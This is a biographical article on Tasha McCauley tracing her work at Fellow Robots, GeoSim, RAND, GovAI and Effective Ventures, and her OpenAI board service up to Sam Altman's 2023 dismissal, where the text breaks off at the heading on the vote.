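# Tasha McCauley: her career in robotics, AI policy and on the OpenAI board

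## Education, robotics and 3D city models

Tasha McCauley is an American technology entrepreneur who has worked in robotics, 3D mapping and AI policy. She is best known for serving from November 2018 to November 2023 on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Around 2013 she co-founded Fellow Robots, a robotics company in Silicon Valley. She has also been chief executive of GeoSim Systems, an Israeli company that makes 3D models of cities. The Future of Life Institute lists her as a signatory of the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 principles for safe and beneficial AI that came from a January 2017 meeting in California. She has held an adjunct post at RAND, an American policy research institute, and a board seat at the British charity Effective Ventures UK. The official Companies House entry, *EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION (UK)*, lists her as a "person with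 significant control" of the charity until 14 March 2024. In 2026 she is still on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit, according to its *Team* page.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and it funds much work on AI risk. The Charity Commission's *Charity overview EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION* lists two of the movement's projects as examples: Giving What We Can, which looks for the most cost-effective charities working on global poverty, and 80,000 Hours, which publishes research on the ethics of choosing a career. An independent director is a board member who is not employed by the organisation and has no financial stake in it.

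### Schooling

McCauley described her early schooling in *Tasha McCauley* (2014), a July interview with ChiTAG, an organisation for the toy and game industry. The interviewer had met her at HATCH, a conference for people in creative fields, where she had brought a robot.

McCauley went to an elementary school called the Open School, where Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, had started an educational technology programme with support from Apple. In the early 1990s the school had one computer for every two pupils, which was very unusual, but McCauley put more weight on how the pupils used them. They learned to code and did their assignments in HyperCard, rather than using the computers in place of books or pencils. HyperCard was an Apple program from before the World Wide Web that let people with little training build linked screens of text, pictures and buttons.

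In a typical assignment, pupils studied some animals in their environment and then built a HyperCard program that modelled how the animals behaved. They did the same with physical properties and interactions. Building the program was the more demanding stage, because a child who wanted a simulated animal to move had to decide what made it move. McCauley called this a beautiful way to absorb lessons in biology, physics and sociology, and recalled that many of the projects were themselves educational games. Kay remained a mentor to her in adult life. This account comes from her own fond recollections some twenty years later.

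Her higher education is much harder to establish. A celebrity website credits her with a master's degree from the University of Southern California, but that is weak evidence, and neither GovAI's short biography nor the 2014 interview includes any qualification that would confirm it.

### Fellow Robots

The robot at the HATCH conference was a telepresence robot. A remote user appears on its screen, sees and hears through its camera and microphone, and steers it around the room.

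McCauley told ChiTAG that a colleague had started an educational programme and wanted to attend its launch at NASA Research Park, a campus beside NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. His twins had just been born and he needed to stay at home, so he asked McCauley and her colleagues to buy him a telepresence robot, through which he could watch the ceremony and meet the students. They decided the robots on sale cost too much and offered to build him one. They had a simple working machine within hours.

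The business idea came out of that job. Several key components had fallen in price at about the same time, and McCauley said this made a cheap telepresence robot "instantly possible". Companies already selling such robots had designed and priced them before prices fell, so a newcomer that moved quickly could match most of what those robots did at a fraction of the cost. Her argument is plausible, but she did not name the components or give the price of her robot or its rivals. A machine that works after a few hours is also not yet a product that a company can sell and repair. She described the robot as the team's first for consumers and did not claim that it had sold.

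The company is not named in the interview, but the robot fits what others have written about Fellow Robots. A trade database entry, DigitalFoodLab's *fellow robots*, puts telepresence robots first among the things the firm built. The engineer Marco Mascorro writes in his own biography, Coursalytics' *Marco Mascorro*, that he started the company in a small lab at NASA Research Park with the astronaut Dan Barry, McCauley "and others". He dates his time as co-founder and chief technology officer from 2013 to 2016. McCauley was thus one of at least four founders. Mascorro does not describe how they divided the work.

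Fellow Robots later moved into shops and changed its name to Fellow AI. Mascorro lists three robots from this period: OSHbot, NAVii and LoweBot, which was for the American hardware chain Lowe's. They served customers and tracked stock, and Mascorro calls them the first fully autonomous robots to do so. He also reports more than $8.4 million from investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, and contracts with Lowe's, Toyota, Walmart's Sam's Club and others. These are a founder's claims in a promotional biography, and "first" in particular deserves some caution.

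None of this should be attributed to McCauley. Mascorro says he created the three robots himself and mentions her only as a co-founder. Neither he nor GovAI gives a date for her departure, so it is unclear whether she was still at the company when it turned to retail. The telepresence robot is the only machine she has publicly described helping to build.

### Singularity University and the Ten to the Ninth Plus Foundation

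DigitalFoodLab traces Fellow Robots to SU Labs, a part of Singularity University. The October 2013 version of Wikipedia's *Singularity University* describes the school as a nonprofit, founded in September 2008, that was not accredited as a four-year university and aimed to supplement such institutions. Its purpose was to teach people about "exponentially advancing technologies", which improve at a compounding rate as computer chips have done, and to get them to apply these technologies to large social problems.

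The school rented its space at NASA Research Park from the government. When NASA announced the lease, it described a nine-week programme for graduate students, a ten-day course for managers and a three-day course for chief executives, with a curriculum covering ten fields. By 2013 the graduate programme had become a ten-week summer course for 80 people a year. More than 3,000 people applied for those places, according to the 2021 version of the Wikipedia article, and a grant from Google paid about half the cost. Google ended the grant, and the school withdrew the programme in 2018.

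McCauley explained the cheap robot in language typical of this school. She told ChiTAG that the lesson was to pay attention to "the progress of exponential technology" and to component prices. Mascorro worked at the school, as a teaching fellow in robotics and AI in 2012 and then as director of its Innovation Lab until 2013.

Profiles of McCauley often say that she also taught at the school, which is plausible given where her company began, but what she taught and when are unconfirmed. Mascorro's biography lists his own posts at the school but none for her, GovAI's biography of her omits the school, and she did not mention it in 2014.

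Her reported role at the Ten to the Ninth Plus Foundation, a small Californian charity, is also unconfirmed. The foundation gives cash grants to organisations that work on advanced technologies to benefit humanity. US nonprofits name their directors in a yearly public return, Form 990. McCauley is not listed as a director in the foundation's 2021 return, reproduced in Siviq's *Ten to the Ninth Plus Foundation*, or in its 2023 return, which Siviq also carries. One officer in both years has the same surname but a different first name, and neither return connects the two people.

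The returns for those years may be too late to show a role for McCauley. The foundation spent about $3.4 million in 2010 and $5.2 million in 2012, but only $24,593 in 2023, of which $24,000 went on two grants. The earlier sums look like the budget of a working school. Cause IQ's *Ten To the Ninth Plus Foundation*, an entry in a database of American nonprofits, lists singularityu.org as the foundation's website and classes it with universities and technological institutes. The foundation was therefore quite probably the legal body behind Singularity University in its nonprofit years, and any role McCauley had there would probably date from when Fellow Robots was getting started. Cause IQ has no full return for any year from 2013 to 2020, the years one would want to check.

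### Her views on technology in 2014

McCauley also gave her views on technology in the ChiTAG interview, four years before she joined the OpenAI board. The conversation was light, with questions about favourite toys and desert islands, and nobody mentioned artificial intelligence by name.

When asked how the speed of change affected her work, McCauley said it made her "value slowness and depth". She quoted a line she attributed to the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, "Man was not meant to live at the speed of light", and took it to mean that human evolution was bound up with the natural world. But she also saw using tools to extend natural abilities as a basic characteristic of being human, and thought the meaning of being human would probably shift as technology became part of human biology. She suggested that future evolution might be less closely tied to nature, without saying whether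 she would welcome this.

McCauley proposed improving the world by creating or promoting tools that teach thinking. Her example was Six Thinking Hats, a method by the writer Edward de Bono that trains people to look at a problem through several frames in turn. She had learned some of it at the Open School, and she thought nobody had yet taught thinking on a large scale. She also saw a role for robotic toys, which let a child write an idea about the world in code and then watch the robot act it out. She hoped for toys that would listen well and respond at the right moment with a lesson suited to the child's age.

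McCauley said that the audio and video parts of telepresence were already commonplace, and that robots that could also reach and move would get to a great many people "piece by piece" as costs fell. She approached the unknown "optimistically and skeptically", by which she meant examining how things work rather than finding fault.

The interviewer also asked a playful question: what single object would she give to everyone in the world? McCauley said she would wait twenty years before choosing, because by then there would be "unimaginably potent tools" and she hoped to have learned much more about what people should have. This was a roboticist's aside about nanotechnology and wishes, too slight to link to her later career. It shows at most that she expected very powerful technology within a couple of decades and saw some value in not rushing to hand it out.

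### GeoSim Systems

GeoSim, the other company in McCauley's business career, was much older than Fellow Robots. Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, interviewed its chief executive, Victor Shenkar, in April 2006. Shenkar had worked on research and development in the Israeli air force, which wanted detailed 3D models of terrain for combat simulation. After he retired, he co-founded Tiltan Systems Engineering, a software company that won a contract for such a model. He then reasoned that cities would be a bigger market, since a metre of Manhattan serves more people than a metre of the Golan Heights. GeoSim began as Tiltan's sister company, with $1 million from Israel's Chief Scientist, a government office that funds industrial research, and $5 million from an Italian partner.

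Shenkar explained to Globes how GeoSim built its city models. Satellites or aircraft photographed the city from above, and GeoSim used these images to make a "wireframe", a bare 3D shell of the buildings accurate to within 15 centimetres. Vehicles then drove through the streets taking pictures in every direction, from the ground to the sky. Software matched these pictures to the wireframe by their coordinates, which gave each wall its real appearance. Staff fixed by hand what the software could not, such as a parked car that hid part of a building or a sign too blurred to read. GeoSim planned to update each model once a year.

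The hard part was doing this cheaply. Shenkar said that a model of Los Angeles was still unfinished and that one of Helsinki had run over budget and turned out poor. GeoSim's target was $1–2 million per city. Philadelphia had cost $1 million, and the smaller Italian city of Lucca would cost several hundred thousand dollars, half of it paid by the municipality. During fieldwork in Philadelphia, the slow-moving camera trailer worried the Secret Service until the organisers explained what it was for, according to ISRAEL21c's *Israeli technology creates American virtual cities*.

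In those years the company saw the public as its main audience. It expected people to use its models to find their way around a city, look up a restaurant they half remembered, check the view from a flat before renting it, or meet friends on a virtual street with paid billboards. The University of Pennsylvania, whose campus GeoSim also modelled, wanted to attract applicants and to see how proposed buildings would look on 18 acres of newly acquired land. According to ISRAEL21c, each applicant would receive the virtual campus on a CD.

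Later material is more about running a city. An undated partner page, Centre for Digital Media's *GeoSim Cities*, describes models in which every tree, traffic light and parking meter is a separate object that users can search for, count and link to live information about its condition. The page also includes the promotional claim, unsupported by any test, that the company works ten times faster than traditional methods allow. By January 2016 GeoSim had a virtual Vancouver to show, and a clip of it opened the second day of a technology conference in British Columbia, according to Viewpoint Vancouver's *Virtual Vancouver* (2016).

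Some profiles call McCauley a co-founder of GeoSim, which appears to be a mistake. ISRAEL21c names Shenkar as the founder, and the company was already finishing its model of Philadelphia in 2006. GovAI describes McCauley as "former CEO of GeoSim Systems, and co-founder of Fellow Robots", and a reader could easily confuse the two titles.

GovAI does not say when McCauley was chief executive or what she did in the job. Shenkar still held the post in April 2006, so McCauley must have started later. She did not mention GeoSim in the July 2014 interview, which may mean that she had not yet joined, but the interviewer had met her with a robot and had little reason to ask about maps.

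## RAND, GovAI and Effective Ventures

McCauley has also held posts at three nonprofits. She was a researcher at RAND, with no say in running the organisation. She advised GovAI and later became a director there. She was also one of a handful of people legally responsible for Effective Ventures UK (EV UK), a large charity, during a crisis that ended with its board deciding to break it up.

### RAND

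RAND runs four federally funded centres that advise the US government, and it also works for universities, foundations, companies and international organisations.

McCauley was an adjunct senior management scientist at RAND. *Management Scientist*, a RAND job advert, describes the role as studying how organisations and processes work, on subjects from global supply chains to workforce policy. It lists analytical skill, technical knowledge and academic or industry experience as qualifications, and McCauley's years in technology companies could have counted as industry experience. "Adjunct" means she was not on the regular staff. Her post was probably part-time, like an adjunct job RAND advertised in Alaska, which offered 10 to 20 hours a week for a fixed term, without benefits. That job is only a rough guide, because it was a junior one collecting data in schools.

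The evidence for McCauley's RAND title dates from November 2023 to May 2024. Fortune (2023) gave the title on 18 November, the day after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and so did Goswami and Capoot in *Sam Altman’s back*, a CNBC report from later that month. Reporters often copy such titles from one another or from an online profile. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), which lists the same title in a staff list dated May 2024, is a better source because McCauley was on GovAI's advisory board and could have corrected it. Her start and end dates at RAND are unknown. GovAI's 2026 biography of her omits RAND, perhaps because she has left or because somebody shortened the text.

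There is no known RAND publication or staff profile under her name. An adjunct can advise on a project or comment on drafts without being listed as an author, so she may still have contributed, but there is no known work to judge. Her title does not show whether she worked on AI, although RAND was expanding its work in that field and hired the researcher Lennart Heim from GovAI to lead part of it.

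The CNBC report includes an October 2014 photograph whose caption calls her GeoSim's director of business development. She probably became the company's chief executive later.

### GovAI

Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, founded GovAI in 2018 at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It succeeded two smaller research groups, one at Yale and one at Oxford, and left the university in 2021. GovAI studies how governments and AI companies should handle the technology, focusing mainly on security threats, and trains people to work in the field.

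GovAI was growing fast when McCauley was an adviser. It spent $3.9 million in 2023 and had 25 people by May 2024. Its researchers surveyed experts from industry, universities and civil society on 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, and found a high level of agreement on many safety measures. In another paper, GovAI researchers argued that some powerful future models may be too dangerous to release for anyone to download and modify. GovAI also lent staff to the British government while it was preparing the first global AI Safety Summit.

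An advisory board gives advice, which the staff may ignore. A board of directors is legally responsible for the organisation: it can typically appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and it must approve the most important decisions. In May 2024 McCauley was on GovAI's advisory board with four others:

- Dafoe, who by then worked at Google DeepMind;
- Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who had also been on the OpenAI board;
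- Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher and former EV UK trustee;
- Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that was GovAI's largest funder.

GovAI was not yet a separate legal body at that point, so it had no board of directors of its own. When it left Oxford, it became a project of Effective Ventures, its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that takes a project under its own legal identity, so that the project can receive donations and employ people without setting up a charity. Effective Ventures, where McCauley was a trustee until March 2024, was therefore legally responsible for GovAI. She may well have advised GovAI while sharing legal responsibility for it, but GovAI does not say when she joined the advisory board.

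In the annual report, GovAI said it would leave Effective Ventures in 2024, revise its advisory board, and then make the revised board its board of directors. By 2026 GovAI had four directors: McCauley, Toner, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge University. Only McCauley and Toner had served on the 2024 advisory board. GovAI is now an American charity with a British subsidiary, so as a director McCauley has authority over it that she did not have as an adviser.

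How she has used that authority is not public. GovAI lists more than 60 research outputs from January 2023 to March 2024, and McCauley is not among the named authors. GovAI has also not described any advice she gave. Critics have argued that her connection to Toner through GovAI made her less independent at OpenAI.

### Effective Ventures and the collapse of FTX

Effective Ventures consisted of two linked charities, EV UK and EV US, each with its own board. By November 2022 they housed about a dozen projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and GovAI. McCauley became a director of EV UK on 1 July 2021, according to Companies House. Directors of such a charity are also its trustees, whom the Charity Commission's *Trustees Effective Ventures Foundation* defines as the people responsible for controlling its "work, management and administration".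 EV UK had no chief executive until November 2022, so its unpaid board made decisions that paid managers make elsewhere.

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders were major donors to effective altruism. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a jury later convicted one of them, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Eight days after the filing, EV UK reported the collapse to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. EV UK held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and related bodies at the time.

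Two of EV UK's trustees had links to the donor. Nick Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, the exchange's charitable arm, and William MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to its Future Fund. EV UK excluded both from decisions about the bankruptcy.

According to the dates at Companies House, EV UK had five trustees in November 2022, which left three who could deal with FTX. One of those three resigned on 11 February 2023, and the next new trustee, Lincoln Quirk, didn't join until 23 May. For the more than three months in between, McCauley and Claire Zabel were the only trustees who could decide what EV UK did about FTX.

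The first problem was that the charity could break the law by spending the money, or even by giving it back, if it came from a crime. The trustees set it aside and obtained a "defence against money laundering" from the National Crime Agency. This defence protects people who report a suspicion before they deal with the property.

The trustees also had to improve the charity's management. Effective Ventures had become careless with its finances as it grew, and in 2022 some projects had spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. EV UK appointed an interim chief executive in November 2022, and the two charities then hired lawyers and more experienced finance staff. Even with chief executives in place, the boards met for an hour twice a week for many months. On legal advice, the charities also restricted what staff and board members could say in public about FTX, which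 may be one reason McCauley has given no account of this work.

The charities hired the law firm Mintz to investigate their relationship with FTX. Mintz carried out dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. It found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. The investigation and related legal work cost more than $750,000. The charities published the main conclusion but not the details, so outsiders cannot check how Mintz reached it.

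The FTX estate, which collects the bankrupt company's remaining assets to repay its creditors, also had a claim against the charities, since an estate can try to recover money the company gave away before it failed. EV UK took independent legal advice and paid back $4,246,503, roughly the amount it had set aside. EV US paid back $22.5 million, as Habryka, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, reported from the court papers. Together the charities returned everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. They gave up any chance of keeping part of the money but removed a legal threat to every project they housed, including those that had never taken FTX money.

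The shared risk is also why Effective Ventures decided to break up. Its projects had no separate legal identity, so a lawsuit over one could endanger the rest. In December 2023 the charities announced that all the projects would become independent, probably within one to two years. GovAI's separation was part of this plan.

The board made these decisions, some of them jointly with EV US. McCauley was one of the few people in a position to make them, but no published minutes or votes show what she proposed, supported or opposed.

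### Her departure from EV UK

Effective Ventures announced in February 2024 that McCauley and Zabel would step down. In a message of thanks, the charity said both had wanted to leave about a year earlier but had stayed to see it through the crisis, settle its future and find new trustees. The register makes this easy to believe, because if McCauley had left in the spring of 2023, before Quirk arrived, Zabel would have been the only trustee able to handle FTX matters. McCauley's term ended on 14 March 2024. She left the board of a related company the same day, according to Companies House's *Effective Ventures Limited*.

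Companies House records that McCauley, Zabel and Quirk each became a "person with significant control" of the charity on 21 September 2023, the day MacAskill resigned. British companies must register people with this status, including anyone who holds more than a quarter of the votes. MacAskill's departure cut the board from four people to three, so if each trustee had one vote, each one's share rose from exactly a quarter to a third. This is probably the whole reason for the change, which does not suggest that McCauley owned the charity or had more power than her colleagues.

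### The Charity Commission's inquiry

The Charity Commission opened a formal inquiry into EV UK on 19 December 2022. It saw no sign of wrongdoing by the trustees at that stage, but it saw possible risks to the charity's assets (*Regulator investigates charity linked to failed cryptocurrency platform*). It published its findings on 22 May 2024, about two months after McCauley left the charity.

The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that, in responding to FTX's collapse, the trustees had complied with their legal duties to protect the charity's money, acted "diligently and quickly", and cooperated fully. It found no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests, or that conflicts of interest over the FTX grants had gone unmanaged. It did not assess trustees individually or name McCauley, but most of its praise was for the trustees without links to FTX,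 of whom she was one.

The Commission was more critical of how EV UK worked before the collapse. New trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts of interest until October 2022, more than a year after McCauley joined. Neither trustees nor staff had formal training on the subject, and it was not always clear whether the two trustees with FTX roles were acting for the charity or for the foundation. EV UK had not followed its financial rules or reviewed them regularly as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. McCauley shares responsibility for these failings from July 2021, although some began earlier.

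The inquiry also covered a second report, which the trustees filed in February 2023. It concerned a safeguarding incident that involved a former trustee and happened before that person joined the board. The Commission found that the trustees had investigated the incident on their own initiative, but advised them to strengthen their revised safeguarding policies further.

Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the outcome as a finding of "no wrongdoing", which is a fair description. It also quoted the Commission's remark that the charity had "sought to put these things right at the earliest opportunity". In the Commission's original sentence, "these things" refers to weaknesses in the charity and its governance.

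Some supporters of the movement were less satisfied than the regulator. In a comment under the announcement *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards*, one reader asked why trustees who could not take part in so much of the work had stayed for nine months or more after the collapse. The reader thought replacing them should have been an early priority, and noted that a member of the EV US board had resigned in April 2023 over the boards' strategy. This is a reasonable criticism of the whole board, including McCauley, since a larger board would have depended less on two people. But the charities struggled to recruit trustees because the work was unpaid, stressful and under heavy public scrutiny, and until the settlement they could not show candidates the confidential legal advice they needed to understand the role.

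### Ties to effective altruism

McCauley had close ties to effective altruism. For more than two and a half years she was one of the trustees legally in charge of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed some of the movement's main organisations. Before the FTX collapse, the charity considered candidates' familiarity with effective altruism when choosing trustees, so she very probably knew the movement well when she joined.

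None of McCauley's three posts came with a public statement of her views on effective altruism or AI risk. Her signature on the Asilomar principles is better evidence of what she thinks about AI than her seat at EV UK, because a trustee's job is to look after the charity and does not require agreement with everything its projects publish. Effective altruists also disagree about how much AI matters compared with, for example, global poverty, and EV UK housed projects on both. Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board*, which is typical of the press coverage, mentions her ties to the movement and then describes it as one that claims to put the dangers of AI ahead of short-term profit. Readers will naturally take this as a description of McCauley herself.

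## Joining and serving on the OpenAI nonprofit board

### A charity in control of a company

McCauley joined OpenAI's board in November 2018, when OpenAI was still only a charity. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

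Four months later the charity set up a company, OpenAI LP, to raise money. OpenAI (2019) explained that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and that no existing legal structure let it raise such sums while serving its mission. It made OpenAI LP a "capped-profit" company, in which investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in and anything above that went to the charity. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

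The charity's board controlled the company. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025), the charity wholly owned a management company, which controlled the for-profit business. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time. Those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including every decision about payouts to investors and staff.

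Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, later sued it for abandoning its charitable mission, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit has no owners and that its directors owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He said directors do not manage the organisation but may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer, but this part of his testimony was a general account of what nonprofit boards do.

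OpenAI's directors also had the much less common power to decide when the company had achieved AGI. This mattered commercially because Microsoft, the largest investor, had a licence only for "pre-AGI" technology, according to the article *Non-profit motives*.

The board could dismiss the chief executive, but it depended on him to tell it what the company was doing and had few means of checking his work. "Our mandate was to be able to oversee the for-profit underneath us," McCauley testified, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, but the directors could not trust what they were told. Helen Toner, her fellow director, testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) report that this did not surprise Toner, who was "used to the board not being very informed".

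The sums at stake also grew while McCauley was a director. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, gives the terms of Microsoft's investments from a filing by Musk's lawyers. Microsoft's return on its first $1 billion was capped at 20 times the investment, and its return on a further $2 billion in 2021, which neither company announced, was capped at six times. The cap on the $10 billion deal of 2023 also started at six times, or $60 billion, but was to rise by 20% a year, doubling in about four years. The charity kept control of the company but would get just 2% of profits until outside investors had received $261 billion. Heath does not report how any director voted on these deals.

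### Her appointment

McCauley joined the board in November 2018, according to the Mendocino Voice's court report, though it calls her Natasha. Two older sources fit this date. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, compiled from tax filings and archived web pages the day after Altman's dismissal, reports that OpenAI's Form 990 for 2018 lists her as a director. OpenAI also named her as a non-employee director in its March 2019 post about the new company.

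The March 2019 post is the weakest of the three sources because it is probably wrong about another director. It lists Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI who was close to Musk, but OpenAI's homepage on the same day and the Form 990 for 2019 both list Sue Yoon instead. Local News Matters (2026), reporting Zilis's testimony, dates her arrival to 2020. The tax return shows that McCauley was on the board by the end of 2018, so her membership doesn't depend on the post. The exact month she joined depends on the court report.

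OpenAI seems never to have announced McCauley's appointment, and Loeber could find no source on when or how she joined. By contrast, when the former Republican congressman Will Hurd joined in May 2021, OpenAI (2021) published a post in which Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman, explained what he would bring. OpenAI welcomed Toner similarly that September. But Yoon and the investor Reid Hoffman had also joined quietly in 2018, so the lack of an announcement for McCauley was not unusual for the time.

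When Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI (2018) said that four directors remained, that it would add another soon, and that it would expand the board further over time. Its reasons for choosing McCauley are much less clear. Neither the court reports nor OpenAI's posts identify who proposed her. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often covers effective altruism, was "not sure how Tasha McCauley got her seat".

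Holden Karnofsky, the founder of Open Philanthropy, may have brought McCauley onto the board, which he joined in 2017 when his organisation gave OpenAI $30 million. This is a guess based on shared connections, and McCauley became a trustee of EV UK only in 2021. She could equally have been chosen for her background in robotics, since OpenAI was doing robotics research in 2018.

### From nine directors to six

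The table follows the board's membership through McCauley's term. Most of the dates come from Loeber.

| Date | Change | Directors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Musk leaves; Altman, Brockman, Karnofsky and Ilya Sutskever remain | 4 |
| March to September 2018 | Hoffman, Adam D'Angelo and Yoon join | 6 or 7 |
| November 2018 | McCauley joins | 7 or 8 |
| 2019 or 2020 | Zilis takes over from Yoon | 8 |
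| May 2021 | Hurd joins | 9 |
| September to November 2021 | Toner joins and Karnofsky leaves | 9 |
| January to July 2023 | Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd leave | 6 |

The count for 2018 is uncertain because Hoffman dates his own arrival to March, but his name is missing from that year's Form 990.

The three directors who left in 2023 did so for different reasons. Hoffman cited possible conflicts with his investments. He had co-founded Inflection, a rival AI company, and in October 2022 Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to colleagues that he felt "betrayed". A reader of Loeber's post, citing the news site Semafor, replied that Altman had forced Hoffman out. Zilis left in March. She wrote to a friend that she had to resign because of Musk's competing AI effort, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Hurd left in July to run for president, and American charities may not take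 part in election campaigns.

The board did not replace any of them. That left the six directors whom Fan and Nguyen list in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology: three employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and three outsiders (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner).

Each outsider's vote now counted for more. If decisions required a simple majority of all directors, the three employees needed two of the six outsiders to reach five votes on a board of nine, but only one outsider to reach four on a board of six. The outsiders could also outvote management if they stayed together and won over one employee. An even split would block any decision, including the appointment of new directors.

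The shift was probably even greater for votes on payouts. Sutskever held about $4 billion in vested shares by November 2023, according to Heath, and Brockman very probably had a stake too. If the 2019 voting rule still applied, neither could vote on payouts to investors and staff. That would have left four voting directors, with McCauley, Toner and D'Angelo forming a majority.

Sutskever saw that the departures mattered. *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI Deposition* (2025) recounts that in his sworn pretrial testimony he spoke of whether the board's majority was "obviously friendly with Sam". Loeber thought the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three departing directors had stayed. Four votes are a majority of seven as well as of six, so a seventh director would have had to change somebody's mind or warn Altman to affect the outcome.

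### Her work as a director

Most of what is public about McCauley's work on the board before autumn 2023 comes from her 2025 deposition and Toner's, and Heath published excerpts from both. They cover a few episodes from the end of her five-year term. Little is known about her first four years, but she testified at the trial that she had been "cautiously optimistic" when she joined because she thought OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors.

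Toner testified that Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to Hurd's campaign while expecting Hurd "to come back onto the board". In her clearest recorded intervention, McCauley, like D'Angelo and Toner, told Altman that this seemed very inappropriate, and he dropped the idea. A director who owes the chief executive a large favour is badly placed to judge him. The episode probably took place during Hurd's presidential campaign, in the second half of 2023. Heath places it before Hurd first joined the board, but Toner was not yet a director then, and "come back" implies that Hurd had already left.

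McCauley also took part in an unsuccessful attempt to enlarge the board. Keach Hagey, a biographer of Altman, called it "a year-long power struggle about who should be on the board", according to TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*. The directors considered four people who worked on AI safety: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner recalled that Altman generally proposed people from commercial start-ups instead, stalled, and contributed to the deadlock. McCauley agreed that the board had failed to add independent members or a safety expert, and said this had increased the directors' concerns.

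One of Altman's candidates was Bret Taylor, who now chairs OpenAI's board. McCauley doubted that Taylor could make decisions about Altman impartially. She recalled, with some hesitation, that D'Angelo had interviewed Taylor and that Taylor may himself have mentioned his many connections to Altman.

Between summer 2022 and April 2023, the board also discussed which outside interests should disqualify a director. Toner testified that they settled on a fairly narrow test, which ruled out anyone closely involved with a company that was training its own advanced language models to compete with OpenAI's. In April 2023, Altman suggested that D'Angelo should leave because his company, Quora, had a chatbot called Poe. Toner objected that Poe ran on other companies' models, so it did not disqualify him under the test. She recalled that other directors also raised questions but did not name them, so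 McCauley's part in that exchange is unknown.

### The dispute over her independence

Loeber argued in November 2023 that McCauley was not truly independent. She and Toner both sat on the advisory board of GovAI, which he called "highly ideological". He thought this tie made it too predictable that they would vote alike, on a board of only six. He added that GovAI got most of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose founder, Karnofsky, had left OpenAI's board because his wife was helping to start Anthropic, a major competitor. Loeber would have asked McCauley to give up her seat to "a true independent Director". He did not accuse her of acting on a conflict, and the board's reasons for dismissing Altman were still unclear when he wrote.

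A shared interest in AI policy is not a financial conflict. OpenAI's 2019 rules restricted directors with a stake in the company, and the board's later test concerned companies that trained competing models. GovAI trains no such models, so McCauley met both standards. Her link to Anthropic is also remote. She advised a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy funded, but she has no known post at Open Philanthropy or Anthropic, and Karnofsky had left OpenAI's board two years earlier.

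That answers the charge of a financial conflict but not Loeber's worry about voting, because two people with no money at stake can still rely too much on each other's judgement. The known episodes give limited support to that worry. McCauley and Toner agreed about the Hurd donation, but so did D'Angelo, who had no role at GovAI. The pair also needed two more votes to decide anything on the six-member board.

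The list of board candidates supports Loeber's case more. If Cotra, another GovAI adviser by 2024, had joined OpenAI's board, three of its seven directors would have come from the same small circle. Loeber also missed a stronger tie than the one he criticised. McCauley was a trustee of EV UK, GovAI's legal home, so she owed a duty to a second organisation with an interest in AI policy. The two duties are not known to have clashed in any decision.

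A second reply is that a charity with a safety mission may want directors who care about safety, a view OpenAI's leaders took themselves. In OpenAI's announcement that Toner was joining the board, Altman called her emphasis on safety "critical for our efforts and mission". In 2026 the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Christiano, one of the four safety candidates from 2023, to its board. OpenAI has continued to recruit people for their interest in AI risk, which makes it hard to argue that this interest disqualifies a director.

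But while this reply justifies having such directors, it doesn't explain why two of the three outsiders had to serve on the same advisory board. That overlap mattered far less when the board had nine members. So Loeber's complaint works better as a criticism of the whole board, which left three seats empty, than as a reason for McCauley in particular to resign.

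## The dismissal of Sam Altman and her public account of it

On 17 November 2023, McCauley and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. He returned within days, and she left the board. Her main public explanations are an article she wrote with Helen Toner for The Economist in May 2024 and a deposition that a jury in California watched in May 2026.

### The vote

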